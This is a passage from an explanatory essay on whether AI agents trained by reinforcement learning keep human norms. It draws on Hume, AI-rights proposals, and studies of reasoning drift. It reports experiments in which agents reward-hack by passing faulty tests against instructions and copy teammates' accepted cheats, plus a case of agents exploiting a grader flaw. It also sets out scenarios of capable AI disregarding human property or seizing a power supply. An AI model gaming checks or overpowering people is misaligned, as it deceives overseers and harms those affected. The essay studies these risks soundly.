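They also trained three small models on school mathematics problems, by imitation and by reinforcement learning. They measured readability by checking whether other models could guess the answer from parts of each chain of thought, without seeing the problem. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but Qwen's was almost unchanged. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering.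 Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it would explain why the most advanced models drift.

Copies of Llama and Gemma trained separately by reinforcement learning were also worse at guessing answers from one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. Each had developed its own habits, like the left-driving and right-driving populations in the grid town.

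Other inherited conventions, such as forms of address, could disappear in the same way if the rewards did not depend on them. Training is more likely to preserve these conventions if it rewards a system for acting in ways that people understand and accept.

### Norms and unequal power

Rewards protect a norm more directly when the victims of a breach can retaliate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger (never cooperating again after the partner defects) deters a patient player because defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. If the partner could take away only 0.1 points per round, the later losses would total 0.9 points at a discount factor of 0.9, less than the 2 points gained by defecting.

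In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that people have rules of property only because the rules are useful. If everything were abundant, nobody would bother to own things, and in a famine necessity would override ownership. He then imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". People would be bound "by the laws of humanity" to treat them gently, but not by justice. The creatures would have no property, and would keep what they held only as long as people let them.

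Hume thought people were in this position towards animals. Europeans had imagined themselves equally superior to the peoples they colonised, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Many nations also barred women from owning property.

In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1980) argues that Hume mainly had women in mind. She objects that people can have rights under rules they did not make, as children do. On her most charitable reading, Hume meant only that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to protect them.

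Even this weaker claim is worrying if AI agents become much more capable than people. But for now, the agents are closer to Hume's creatures, because people can shut them down, retrain them or take away their computing power, and the law treats them as property.

But an individual can be powerless against an agent even when humanity as a whole is not. Reinforcement learning teaches an agent to take people into account only if their reactions affect its reward. Hume's argument therefore already applies to bystanders whose objections don't affect the reward, such as people an agent pushes past in a queue, even if the agent's abilities are limited.

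*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that much more capable AI systems might respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation as a thief. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's workings for signs of dishonesty, and so make agreements that people could not join. People would then be like the unarmed apple-gatherers in Perolat and colleagues' simulation, who had no way to make the one armed agent share its territory.

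One reply is that designers can build in concern for others, so that an agent treats people well even when it gains nothing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds a strong initial case that current language models can reliably follow stated norms, but it draws on the philosopher John Rawls to distinguish following principles of justice from being committed to them. A society whose citizens merely conform may fracture when the balance of power changes.

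An agent's commitment is hard to test while people hold power over it, because an agent that cares about them and one that merely conforms may behave alike. Concern for others could also fade in later training if the rewards didn't depend on it. Hume's own example is discouraging too, because the Europeans mistreated colonised peoples despite presumably being capable of compassion.

Human law offers another kind of protection. A frail person can own a house because courts and police will defend their ownership. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states already have a legal duty to protect people from catastrophic harm by AI, and would keep that duty even if AI systems gained rights. But states can fulfil that duty only while they can restrain the systems.

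Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that threats of punishment would be enough. If an AI system has goals its owner does not share, it can already expect the owner to shut it down or reprogram it, so further penalties would add little. They propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Both sides would then gain from continuing to trade, and an attack would end those gains. People would have a way to make those who mistreat them worse off, which Hume's creatures lacked.

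This protection lasts only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for its search. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it does better to seize the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would do little good in that case.

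### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also develop local norms by watching one another, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents pick up reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for checking it was wrong, so every correct program failed. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code just to satisfy them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. The agents working alone all ran on a model called gpt-5.6-luna, and only 7% of them cheated.

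Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the cheats came from actual teammates, and teams that saw one may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each record contained:

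| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was enough to change the behaviour of all three models. The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

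Rejecting cheats reduced copying but didn't stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated too.

Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code more often when it was labeled as accepted. But many also copied rejected cheats, probably because a cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

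Nobody punished the honest agents for not cheating, so the accepted cheat was more like a precedent than a full norm. Honest agents could influence the group by objecting, but they had less influence once the record showed the cheat as accepted. A warning in the team's chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 when the cheat carried no label, but 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed that it had been accepted.

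The cheating also partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted then cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost vanished. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models did not change during these experiments, so a bad precedent could fade. It might last longer if developers trained later models on accepted work, but Vaid leaves that question open.

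Not every model followed the group. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes a DeepMind report in which an agent discovered by itself how to cheat. A hundred agents working together on 71 open problems solved 37 correctly in just under an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. Some had been reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly concludes from other cases that individually safe agents often do not form a safe group.

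### What would preserve human norms, and at what cost?

Developers could penalise an agent throughout training for straying from human behaviour, as researchers did with the human-regularised Diplomacy agents and the driving anchor. Such a penalty preserves arbitrary conventions without lowering the reward.

The penalty can limit performance where an agent could do better than people. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach, but their measure counts gains in accuracy as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 0.14 from its answers alone, even if it writes perfect English. At 99.99% the drift is 0.60, and it keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%. The proof therefore does not show that readable reasoning must lower performance, and DeepSeek's small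 loss in coding suggests that any reduction need not be large.

A lasting penalty also needs a fixed reference. DeepSeek-AI weakly penalised R1-Zero for straying from a reference model, but replaced that model every 400 steps with the latest version of R1-Zero. The penalty therefore limited how fast R1-Zero changed but set no limit on the total change.

Staying close to human behaviour might not stop cheating from spreading either. Vaid cites research showing that people also break rules more often after seeing signs that others have.

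Written rules are easy to state and change, and can cover cases that rarely arise. But Vaid's agents had a clear rule in their instructions, and most broke it once they could see from the record that the system accepted cheats. A rule needs checks that agree with it, and those can take a lot of work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which someone has to write. Designers also have to foresee the situation and put the rule into words, which is much easier for software tests than for tact.

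Ongoing human feedback can correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. It can also give people some of the power that Hume's creatures lacked, if developers ask everyone the agent affects, not just its users. Gathering this feedback takes people's time, and it takes more as the number of agents and tasks grows.

Agents can also learn to exploit feedback. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings only approximate how helpful a conversation was, so a model can learn to get good ratings in ways nobody intended. Developers can reduce the rating work by training a second model to predict which answers are more helpful, but its predictions are another approximation. When DeepSeek-AI tried this, predicted helpfulness kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. The company therefore used such preference rewards only in the last 400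 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Unjust and outdated inheritance

The human record also preserves norms that people would be better off without. It includes laws that denied women property and many texts that treat those laws as natural. Suppose the lenders in a record refused 30% of qualified applicants from one group and 10% from another. If an agent's rewards did not depend on whom it refused, a penalty for straying from human behaviour would keep it refusing people at the same rates. The penalty would preserve this discrimination as reliably as it would preserve the convention of driving on a particular side of the road.

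The record also contains criticism of such practices. Hume himself called men's power over women a "severe tyranny". But a model of what people usually did will give little weight to a minority who objected, so developers have to decide which human norms to keep. Written rules and feedback let them make this choice openly, though the people who write the rules or give the feedback have their own prejudices.

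Learning from scratch would not necessarily remove the injustice found in human institutions. If Hume is right, agents with very unequal power would have little reason to develop rules that protect the weak, and might reproduce some of the worst of those institutions without reading about them.

A fixed anchor would also preserve outdated customs. R1's training texts ended in July 2024, so an anchor built from them would keep pulling agents back towards the customs of that time.

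They could rebuild the anchor from newer data, but this data will increasingly reflect the habits of AI systems. Deng admits picking up expressions such as "byte-identical" from coding agents. If many people do the same, models trained on a new record of human language will learn some of the conventions that earlier models drifted into.
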